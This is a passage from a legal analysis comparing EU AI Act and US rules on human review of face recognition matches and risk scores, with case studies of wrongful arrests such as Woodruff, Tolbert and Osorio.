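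The deployer's main duty is in Article 26(2), which requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). Together, the two articles cover most of what a meaningful review needs, except enough time. A police force could train its examiners well and then give them several hundred candidate lists a day. "Support" could be read to include enough staff, but the article doesn't define it. The Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles and could address workload in them.

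### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) adds a stronger requirement for remote biometric identification, which includes live and retrospective face searches. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (Springlex, 2024) excludes from this category one-to-one checks that someone is who they claim to be, such as comparing a traveller's face with their passport. The two-person rule also doesn't apply to fraud flags or risk scores, so one official can review those alone.

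The main uncertainty is whether two people have checked a result "separately" if the second can see the first one's answer. A weak reading requires only that each person perform a check. Recital 73, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this reading some support. One of the two can be the person operating the system, and it may be sufficient for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. The recital is also meant to avoid unnecessary burden or delay.

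On a stronger reading, each person has to reach a conclusion without relying on the other's, because "separately" would otherwise add little to "at least two". Article 14 also includes a warning to reviewers against relying too much on the machine, and it would be odd if the second reviewer could simply rely on the first. But the article doesn't require the system to hide the first answer, and an agency could cite the recital, under which a simple log may be enough.

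The difference can be large. With the numbers from the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 matches are wrong, and each reviewer working alone stops 60% of the wrong matches and 5% of the right ones. The police act on a match only if both reviewers confirm it.

| Second reviewer | Wrong matches acted on | Right matches stopped | Share of actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 40 | 45 | 4.5% |
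| Copies half the time, otherwise judges independently | 28 | 66 | 3.2% |
| Always judges independently | 16 | 88 | 1.9% |

In all three rows, the log would contain two confirmations for every action. To tell the rows apart, an inspector would need to know whether the second reviewer saw the first answer before giving their own. The bottom row is also optimistic, because two people looking at the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes.

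### The exception for police and borders

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". A wrong match is most likely to lead to detention or removal in these areas. If every member state used the exception fully, the rule would apply mainly to organisations that have no power to arrest people.

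The exception is reasonable for live searches, arguably, because the person may have left the station by the time a second officer has examined an alert. A second check can also let more genuine suspects go, as the table shows. Both problems are less serious in a retrospective search, where the police usually have hours or days and can look again at a rejected candidate if other evidence turns up. But the exception doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of search.

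Only a law can remove the second check, so a police chief can't waive it because officers are busy. The article contains no test for when a second check is disproportionate, and a state that drops the check doesn't have to replace it with another safeguard. A challenger could still argue that the law removing the check violates fundamental rights.

It is unclear whether any member state has used the exception. States must notify the Commission of their laws on live face recognition, but Article 14(5) contains no similar duty. A parliament could disapply the rule in one clause of a long police statute without attracting much attention. States also have little reason to hurry, because the rule does not apply until December 2027.

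Even without the two-person rule, the other duties in Articles 14 and 26 would remain, including the need for at least one trained overseer.

### Retrospective searches

Under Article 26(10), police must obtain authorisation from a court or an administrative authority for a targeted search of recorded images for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, either in advance or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

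However, police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exempts the most familiar use, in which officers try to identify an unknown offender from a picture. An innocent lookalike is also most likely to enter an investigation at this stage. Authorisation is more relevant once police know whom they are looking for and want to trace that person through recorded footage.

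The same paragraph bars untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. It also requires police to ensure that no decision with an adverse legal effect is "based solely on the output" of the search. As with the passenger data directive, this could be read either as a prior review rule, which an officer could satisfy by agreeing with the software, or as a corroboration rule.

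The corroboration reading seems to fit the text better. Article 14(5) already requires people to verify the match, so Article 26(10) would add little if their agreement were enough to satisfy it. Article 26(10) also refers to the system's "output", which is naturally something an officer might use as evidence, whereas data protection law refers to "automated processing". A police force could reply that a trained examiner's opinion is itself additional evidence. Until a court settles the point, it is safer for a force to look for evidence that doesn't depend on facial resemblance.

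Police must document each search in the relevant police file and submit annual reports, which leave out sensitive operational details. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That minimum may be too short for someone who challenges an arrest a year later and needs to know how the reviewers confirmed the match.

### The right to an explanation

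Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk Annex III system. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

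Unlike the GDPR's clearest duty to explain, this right to an explanation does not depend on the decision being solely automated. It would therefore help someone whose case a human reviewed only in name. It could also entitle suspects to more explanation than the Law Enforcement Directive does.

However, EU and national law can restrict the right, and police will often have a reason to ask for restrictions. A suspect also has to know that the police used the system in order to use the right, and the directive's rules on informing people let police withhold information. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people under investigation struggle to get meaningful information about these systems and to challenge their results in court.

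### When a tool can escape the high-risk rules

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has completed, detect patterns in past human decisions, or prepare for an assessment.

The exemption for preparatory tools is the most tempting one in enforcement, because a vendor can describe almost any software as preparing for a human decision. The Commission's draft guidelines interpret it narrowly. A preparatory tool may provide general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but a tool meant to produce "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" does not qualify.

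The draft illustrates the boundary with visa files. Software that scans documents, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could be exempt as a narrow procedural tool. That exemption would not cover software that hid documents, labelled some as less useful, suggested next steps or assessed the applicant's credibility. This boundary is sensible because an official can't consider a helpful document they never see, however carefully they review the rest.

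An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is preparatory. A score for someone's risk of offending is therefore high-risk, as is a benefit fraud flag based on a claimant's behaviour or finances.

Face searches are less straightforward because identifying someone may not involve evaluating their behaviour or character. A vendor could say that a candidate list involves no profiling and only prepares for an examiner's work. But the draft treats scoring and ranking as more than a narrow procedural task, and a candidate list ranks particular people as possible suspects, which would be hard to call general information.

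The provider makes the initial assessment of whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons, register the system and give the documentation to national authorities on request. Police and border tools are registered in a non-public part of the EU database, so outsiders have little chance of spotting a doubtful exemption. Providers also can't avoid the rules by splitting one system into harmless-looking parts. Under the draft, linked components, including AI agents, are assessed together if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone.

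The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. The draft's wording could change, and courts would not have to follow the guidelines.

### What applies now

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the bans on profile-based crime prediction and most live face recognition have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the EU published a postponement days before that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

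The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) moves the classification rules and the duties in Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Many police forces will have longer, because the Act's high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market or in service by then only after a significant change to their design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

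The grace period applies to the model of the system, not just to the individual copy. If one force installs a face search system in November 2027, another can buy the same unchanged model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. This gives forces a reason to delay replacing an old algorithm, even if the new one would make fewer false matches.

Large EU databases, such as the Schengen Information System that border guards use to look up wanted people, have a separate deadline. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, their AI components in service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030.

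The postponement does not mention Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The transitional rule also seems to exempt every system now in use, because they all predate that deadline. A request to the police for an explanation under Article 86 would probably fail today.

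### A face search for a robbery suspect

Suppose an unarmed man threatens a cashier in a German shop and leaves with the money. A camera records his face, but nobody knows who he is. Police submit a still to a face search, which returns ten candidates. The top candidate is innocent and was at work in another town.

| Step | Today | Under the 2027 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Running the search | The AI Act requires no authorisation; national law determines which databases police may use | Still no authorisation, because police are identifying a suspect for the first time from facts linked to the robbery |
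| Examining the list | The AI Act sets no standard for the examiner | The examiner needs training and authority, and a system designed for oversight |
| Confirming the match | The AI Act requires no second person | Two people must separately confirm it, unless EU or national law has disapplied the rule |
| Making the arrest | National law sets the level of suspicion; Article 11 of the police directive restricts solely automated decisions | Police also may not base the arrest solely on the output |
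| Afterwards | The suspect has limited access rights under data protection law | Police must also document the search and keep logs; the suspect can request an explanation unless the law restricts it |

The choice of database affects how closely the lookalikes resemble the person sought. The research service of the German Bundestag (2025) explains that police could so far compare wanted photographs only with police databases, but two draft laws from the interior ministry would expand their digital powers. The coalition wants to allow comparison with publicly accessible internet images. Humanistische Union's *Lex Palantir gefährdet Grundrechte* reports that civil society groups criticised the drafts for lacking judicial authorisation and human review of automated analyses.

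The police could help the innocent man most by calling his employer. Nothing in the AI Act requires them to do so today, although national rules on suspicion may lead them to investigate further. In the 2027 version, a second examiner might notice a difference between the faces, but might also make the same mistake as the first. If Article 26(10) is a corroboration rule, the police would need other evidence before arresting him, and they might discover his alibi while looking for it.

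If the police instead identified the real robber and wanted to trace his movements through recorded station footage, they would need authorisation under the 2027 rules. The suspect exception would not allow them to search for him with live face recognition, because Annex II lists organised or armed robbery but not unarmed robbery by one person.

Even for a robbery in 2029, the police can follow the "today" column if they are still using an unchanged system from before December 2027.

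## United States law: probable cause, statutes and court rulings

The United States has no equivalent of Article 22 or the AI Act. No general federal law requires a person to check an algorithm's output before the government acts on it, and no federal statute governs police face searches. An officer who arrests the software's top candidate may still break the law, but usually because the evidence was too weak to establish probable cause or because the officer misled the judge who issued the warrant. Some states and police forces have their own rules.

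Outside criminal cases, the main protection is the constitutional right to due process. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. A hearing lets the recipient answer the allegation, but it doesn't ensure that an official checked the algorithm's output before sending the notice.

### Probable cause and the duty not to mislead the judge

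Probable cause requires more than mere suspicion but much less than proof of guilt, and courts don't attach a percentage to it. To get a warrant, an officer swears a written statement, or affidavit, and a judge or magistrate decides whether the facts in it are enough. This process is the closest American law comes to generally requiring human review of arrests. But police can arrest someone for a felony in a public place without a warrant, in which case a judge reviews the grounds afterwards, normally within 48 hours. The judge also usually sees the officer's account of the evidence, not the photographs or the candidate list.

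In Franks v. Delaware (1978), the Supreme Court gave defendants a way to challenge that account. Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio appeal ruling, sets out how it works:

1. The defendant makes a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the finding of probable cause depended on it. The court must then hold a hearing.
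2. At the hearing, the defendant has to prove that this is more likely than not.
3. The court sets the false material aside. If the rest of the affidavit doesn't amount to probable cause, the warrant is void and the prosecution can't use what the search produced.

Omissions count too, if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly ignored the risk of doing so. Carelessness is not enough. In Ohio, reckless disregard means that the officer had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. An officer who trusts the software completely has no such doubts, so automation bias, which makes false statements more likely, also makes them harder to challenge.

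People wrongly arrested can sue the officer for damages, but qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. Courts usually look for an earlier case with similar facts, which may not exist when the technology is new.

### Woodruff v. Oliver

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes in detail how police came to suspect her.

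The victim had spent part of the day with a woman he didn't know. After he dropped her off, a man with her took his car at gunpoint. A woman later returned the victim's phone to a petrol station. Detective LaShauntia Oliver took stills of her from the station's cameras and requested a face search. The picture was not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff from them, an analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. Another detective put an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff in a lineup, and the victim picked her. Oliver then wrote the affidavit, and a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant. Counting Oliver, seven officials had endorsed the identification or the warrant before anyone went to Woodruff's home.

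Oliver saw the mistake as soon as she met Woodruff, who was visibly pregnant, unlike the woman in the footage. She told a superior, but believed she couldn't disregard a valid warrant. She tried to reach the prosecutor's office but couldn't. At the first court hearing she told the magistrate that police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant, so Oliver had no authority to correct the error she had found. Woodruff spent ten hours in jail, according to Michigan Public (2025), and the charges stood until 7 March.

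Woodruff sued Oliver. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but on 5 August 2025 dismissed the claims without a trial.

Woodruff mainly argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy answered that a court judges a warrant by what is in the affidavit, and that Woodruff had cited no applicable law requiring an officer who knew of no evidence of innocence to investigate further. Woodruff also argued that Oliver had left out important facts. For instance, police records listed a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm, and Oliver had seen none in the footage. Levy accepted that this omission may have been negligent but found that Woodruff hadn't shown it was reckless. Levy also thought the omission immaterial, because the tattoo could have been small, faded or hidden.

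As an outside party, the ACLU made a stronger argument in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). It argued that the face search had tainted the lineup because the software had chosen Woodruff for her resemblance to the suspect. Woodruff's lawyer expressly declined to adopt this argument, so Levy didn't decide it. But she called the ACLU's points about the technology's limits compelling, and observed that nothing in the record showed how the investigator narrowed 73 candidates to one.

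The ruling does not hold that a face match and a lineup together amount to probable cause, because no one with standing raised the question. Levy added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, since no one had pointed to an earlier case that would have warned her. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*.

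### State v. Tolbert

In Cleveland, the dispute was about what the police told the judge. In February 2024, street cameras recorded a man in dark Adidas clothing shooting another man, but detectives couldn't identify him. Six days later, officers watching a live camera saw someone with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk. They followed him on camera to a shop, took stills from its video and sent them to the Fusion Center, a regional intelligence office.

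The Fusion Center ran the stills through Clearview AI's face search software and returned the name of Qeyeon Tolbert, who was on parole. Detectives obtained a warrant for Tolbert's apartment, where they found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit.

The affidavit stated that police had "received an identification" through the Fusion Center. It didn't mention face recognition or the disclaimer on the Fusion Center's report, which told detectives to treat the result as a lead, verify it independently and keep it out of any court filing. A detective who fully followed the disclaimer would have had trouble telling the judge about the search at all. That might explain why the affidavit didn't mention face recognition, but it doesn't explain why the affidavit called the result an identification.

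Judge Richard McMonagle suppressed the evidence in January 2025. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which can't establish probable cause on its own. The comparison is fair given what the issuing judge knew, because the affidavit named an office but gave no reason to trust its identification.

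The appeals court reversed McMonagle's ruling on 25 September 2025 but did not decide whether the warrant was valid. He had not found that the detective lied or was reckless, or considered whether the rest of the affidavit was sufficient, so the court sent the case back for those findings. The state had arguably asked for them already. *Court Won't Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that in February an Ohio appeals court had refused to order the judge to make findings of fact.

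If a court struck out the sentence about the identification, the affidavit would still describe a man who resembled the gunman going in and out of the front of the building. But it would lose Tolbert's parole address, which was in the same sentence and tied the suspect to a particular apartment. A police report dated the day after the warrant explained that the front entrance opens directly into that apartment. Without that fact in the affidavit, the link to the apartment looks weaker, though a court might still find it sufficient.

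Calabrese also sent back a second question, about hidden inferences. Under Ohio law, an officer may draw inferences in an affidavit but must disclose the facts behind any significant inference so that the judge can test it. An inference's significance depends on how relevant it is to probable cause and how complicated the reasoning behind it was. The Fusion Center had described Tolbert as a "likely match", and the affidavit turned this into an identification. This rule may be better than Franks for algorithmic outputs, because it focuses more on the reasoning that the judge couldn't see and less on whether the officer was honest.

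The state has since appealed a second time, which suggests that the trial court suppressed the evidence again. The appeal was pending in April 2026, when the ACLU and other groups filed a brief supporting Tolbert (*Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). The defence lawyers' association NACDL, which joined the brief, says in *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) that the detective "scrubbed his affidavit" of the technology.

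Unlike Woodruff, Tolbert may well have been correctly identified. The Franks rule applies either way because it protects the judge's ability to decide on accurate information.

Disclosing the use of AI can change a judge's decision. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona judge who found no probable cause in a drink-driving case after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the report. The tool helped the officer describe events rather than identify a suspect, so the case is weak evidence about face searches. But it suggests why an officer might prefer not to mention AI.

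### Osorio v. Kilmer

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued Detective Ryan Kilmer, alleging that Kilmer had relied solely on a face match and that the police department's policy treats matches only as leads.

On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, quotes his conclusion that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. He denied Kilmer qualified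 immunity at this stage.

This ruling is the clearest statement so far by an American judge that probable cause requires corroboration. It is provisional because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He could still win if the evidence shows that he had other grounds for suspecting Osorio.

### Why the two lawsuits came out differently

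The most important difference between the cases is that the affidavit in Woodruff's case included a lineup identification by a victim who had spent hours with the suspect. Courts have long accepted eyewitness evidence as a basis for arrest. Osorio alleges that the match was the only evidence.

The victim's pick may not have corroborated the match. The table gives the chance that the person picked is guilty, assuming that witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when the culprit is in the lineup, and pick an innocent lookalike either 8% or 20% of the time. Argueta and colleagues found the 8% rate for a small database and the 20% rate for a larger one.

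| Chance that the lead was right before the lineup | After a pick, if witnesses choose an innocent lookalike 8% of the time | If they choose the lookalike 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 75% |
| 10% | 45% | 25% |

A witness's lineup pick adds some evidence in every case, but it adds less when the lookalike closely resembles the real suspect. The chance that the police have the right person also depends heavily on how reliable the original lead was, which nobody in Woodruff's case knew. If the real suspect had never been in the database, the chance that the lead was correct was zero, and no lineup could have raised it.

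The lawyers' choices and the stage of each case also affected the rulings. Woodruff's lawyer argued that Oliver should have investigated more, which is not the Fourth Amendment test, and declined to make the argument that might have undermined the lineup. Levy ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas Meredith had only the complaint to consider.

The judges also appear to differ on immunity. Levy thought immunity was likely even if the face search had undermined probable cause, because no earlier case involved similar facts. Meredith denied immunity for an arrest made in 2024, before either ruling. The two positions could be reconciled if Levy would define the right more narrowly than Meredith. A right not to be arrested on a face match plus a tainted lineup was new, but courts had for decades recognised a right not to be arrested on an unsupported conclusion, or on a warrant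 that the officer obtained by hiding the truth.

Neither judge's ruling binds the other judge. Officials can usually appeal a denial of immunity before trial, and the Sixth Circuit hears federal appeals from both Michigan and Kentucky, so an appeal by Kilmer could settle the rule for both states.

### State laws on face searches

State legislatures have tried several kinds of rule.

**Corroboration.** Washington's 2020 law forbids police to use a face match as the "sole basis" for probable cause, and Alabama adopted a similar rule in 2022. Maryland's 2024 law requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. A witness's identification in a lineup would probably satisfy Washington's wording, but a defendant in Maryland could argue that a lineup built around the software's candidate isn't independent of the software. Maryland also forbids police to tell witnesses before a lineup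 that face recognition picked out a particular person. Indiana's lineup rule goes further and requires police to have the other evidence before they hold the lineup.

**Review by trained people.** Washington also requires "meaningful human review" when an agency uses face recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including in criminal justice. The definition requires the reviewer to be trained and to have authority to change the decision, but not to have enough time or to actually consider the case. Under Utah's 2021 law, a second trained employee must make an independent visual comparison before the state returns a match to the police. This is close to the stronger reading of the EU's two-person rule.

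**Permission to search.** Montana has required a warrant for most police face searches since 2023. Massachusetts requires a court order but sets a lower standard. Police need only show reasonable grounds to believe that the information would be relevant to an investigation. In both states, judges rule on the search before it has produced a match to check, as they do when authorising live searches in the EU.

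**Disclosure to the defence.** Washington and Maryland require the authorities to tell defendants about the use of face recognition. In State v. Arteaga (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the face recognition software, including its error rates, without relying on such a statute. Witnesses in that case had picked the defendant from photo arrays after a face search.

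A 2022 Virginia law took the unusual approach of barring police from including a face match in an affidavit to establish probable cause. This forces them to find enough other evidence. But the judge may then see a lineup identification without learning that software had chosen the person in the photograph, which the judge would need to know to assess the identification.

Woodruff's case is a useful test of these rules, since everyone agrees that the arrest was a mistake.

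| Rule | Would it have stopped the arrest? |
|---|---|
| The match can't be the only basis for probable cause | Probably not, because the victim had picked her |
| Police need independently obtained evidence | Possibly, if a court held that the lineup depended on the match |
| Police need other evidence before holding a lineup | Probably, unless they had found something else against her |
| Two trained people compare the faces | Probably not, because three people had already approved the match |
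| Police need a warrant to run the search | Probably not, because they were investigating an armed carjacking |
| Prosecutors tell the defence about the search | No, because this comes after arrest |

Detroit changed its policy after the case. Its officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a lineup, and must also have independent and reliable evidence. Police could have looked for such evidence in this case, because the man they found driving the stolen car had told them the woman was a Facebook friend and called her Trinidad Trinity.

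A model police policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (KLC, 2025) cites a state statute on face recognition and specifies that face recognition doesn't by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. But breaking a policy doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. In Virginia v. Moore (2008), the Supreme Court upheld an arrest that state law had forbidden, because the officers had probable cause. Someone arrested in breach of a face recognition statute may therefore have no federal claim, unless the evidence also fell short of probable cause under the Fourth Amendment.

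ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. The bill is not yet law.

### Risk scores and State v. Loomis

The probable cause requirement does not protect a defendant from a risk score at sentencing, because the defendant has already been convicted. The leading case on these scores is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016.

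Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated due process for three reasons. He couldn't check how COMPAS had produced his scores, because the company behind it treated its method as a trade secret. The scores drew on data about groups of offenders, whereas he was entitled to an individualized sentence. They also took his sex into account.

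The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings about the secrecy of the method, its reliance on group data, and studies questioning whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

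The requirement for independent reasons is somewhat like a corroboration rule, but weaker. Police who need more evidence must find a new fact, such as a fingerprint or an alibi that fails when checked. A sentencing judge already has a file containing the criminal record and a description of the offence, and can nearly always name other factors that support the sentence. A judge influenced by the score could therefore write the same explanation as one who ignored it. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, a claim no one could easily test.

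The warnings have a similar problem. A judge who reads them learns that the score may be unreliable but not whether it is wrong about this defendant, and trade secrecy prevents the defence from finding out. The judge could still have no idea how much less weight to give the score.

### Rules for federal agencies

The federal government also sets rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. As under the EU's AI Act, an agency can't avoid the label by adding a human reviewer.

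Agencies must test high-impact AI systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train their operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

This is the closest the United States comes to a general human review requirement, but "suitable" and "where appropriate" give agencies wide discretion. The memorandum sets no minimum review time per case and doesn't require agencies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. The promised appeal also provides review only on request. Agencies can waive the minimum practices for particular uses if they give written reasons.

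The memorandum applies to federal immigration officers but not to city police, and it excludes national security systems. It creates no rights that people can enforce in court, so an immigrant whom officers detained after a careless face match could cite it as evidence of good practice but would need another legal basis for a lawsuit.

### Evidence or decision-maker

American courts mostly examine what evidence supported an action, while European data protection law focuses mostly on whether a human made the decision. The difference matters most when a human decides on insufficient evidence, or when the evidence is sufficient but no human decides.

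An officer who carefully compares two photographs has arguably complied with Article 11 of the EU's police directive, even with no other evidence. Under Meredith's reasoning, an arrest on that basis could still be unlawful, unless a court treated the officer's own comparison as corroboration. If police have the suspect's fingerprints from the scene but nobody checks the match, an American court would probably find probable cause. A European court would ask whether anyone had meaningfully decided to make the arrest.

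The European approach would have done little for Woodruff because so many officials took part. A court could call their involvement symbolic, but only after closely examining work that left almost no record. The American approach failed her because it allowed evidence that the machine had helped to create.

Both approaches have exceptions. Washington State requires meaningful human review, and the EU AI Act's coming ban on decisions based "solely on the output" of a retrospective face search may turn out to be a corroboration rule. The American approach is weak for benefits and debts, though, because no judge needs to find probable cause before an agency sends a demand for money. Unless the recipient contests the demand, the evidence may go unseen by anyone outside the agency.

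## Case reports: wrongful arrests after face matches

The detective in Porcha Woodruff's case realized on meeting her that police had arrested the wrong woman. Lawsuits, police statements and news reports describe similar arrests elsewhere, sometimes in enough detail to follow what each reviewer did. These reports are good evidence of how human review fails, but not of how often, because they cover only the mistakes that somebody discovered and made public.

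### The lookalike problem

Suppose police search a database of 10 million faces with software that wrongly matches one in every million comparisons. On average, the search returns 10 innocent people. If the software also finds the culprit, the list has about 11 people on it, one of whom is guilty. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. Either way, an officer sees faces that resemble the one on camera and usually can't tell whether the culprit's is among them.

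Real databases can be much larger. Florida's statewide system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU's complaint in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), one of the lawsuits below. At the same error rate, a search there would return about 39 false candidates. Clearview AI sells police access to a search of billions of photographs from the internet, which would return 1,000 false candidates for every billion photographs.

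A lineup built around a false match isn't independent confirmation, as the ACLU argued in Woodruff's case. The choice of "fillers", the photographs of people known to be innocent that police place alongside the suspect's, makes this worse. Police choose fillers who look like the suspect. The software picked the false match for resembling the culprit, but the fillers were picked for resembling the false match, so the false match is likely to be the closest face to the one the witness remembers. According to the ACLU, witnesses made this mistake in more than half of the 15 American wrongful arrests it knew of in mid-2026.

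### Five arrests

The facts are better established in some of the five cases below than in others. Killinger, Dillon and Lipps have lawsuits pending, so some of their claims about the officers are still allegations.

| Person | Arrest | Time held | Rule that already treated a match as only a lead | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Detroit, January 2020 | About 30 hours | Warning on the state police report; Detroit's 2019 policy | News reporting; lawsuit settled in 2024 |
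| Jason Killinger | Reno, September 2023 | About half a day | None in Reno | Body camera footage; pending lawsuit |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, August 2024 | Overnight | Jacksonville Beach police order of 2022 | Police records quoted in a pending lawsuit |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, July 2025, for police in Fargo, North Dakota | 163 days | No formal policy in Fargo until March 2026 | Police admissions; pending lawsuit |
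| Alvi Choudhury | Southampton, England | Almost 10 hours | National guidance from the College of Policing | His solicitor's account |

### Williams and Dillon: a witness repeats the match

In October 2018, a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill reconstructed the investigation in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, a 2020 article in the New York Times:

1. A contractor who worked on theft prevention for the shop watched the security video and sent police a copy.
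2. An examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a still from the video through a face search and sent Detroit police a report with Williams's driving licence photograph. A warning in capital letters stated that the report was an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest.
3. Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a lineup of six and showed it to the contractor, who picked him.
4. Officers arrested Williams outside his home.

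The contractor knew the thief's face only from the video, so she was making the same comparison as the software and the examiner, even though the lineup appeared to be eyewitness evidence.

When detectives questioned Williams the next day, he held the still beside his own face, and one detective said the computer must have got it wrong. They kept him in custody until the evening anyway. Around the time of the theft, Williams had posted a video from his car as he drove home from work. The account was private, so police couldn't have found the video on their own, but they could have asked him where he had been.

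In Dillon's case, the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, had several reasons to doubt the match months before the arrest. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen, and O'Connell sent pictures of the suspect to nearby agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search. O'Connell recorded the result in his notes as a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. That figure is a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the suspect.

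O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell said he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was convinced they showed the same man. A colleague later showed a lineup to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Police never showed the girl any photographs. O'Connell sent a warrant request to the prosecutor's office, and a judge signed the warrant.

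By then, according to the complaint, O'Connell had learned three things that pointed away from Dillon:

- The manager had called the man a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
- Licence plate cameras hadn't recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
- Dillon had told O'Connell that he had never visited the town and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

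The warrant application mentioned none of this, but it stated that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge would naturally read that as two pieces of evidence against Dillon.

O'Connell looked for other evidence by requesting the licence plate search, but when it found nothing, he went ahead anyway. The search didn't prove Dillon's innocence, since he could have travelled in someone else's car, but it didn't support the match either. Requiring officers to look for corroboration is therefore much weaker than requiring them to find it.

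Dillon's lawyers write "upon information and belief" before other claims in the complaint that they can't yet document. These include the claims that the sergeant searched with the photographs of the screen and didn't warn O'Connell to treat the match as only a lead. The prosecutor has dropped the charges, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

### Lipps: the search used the wrong picture

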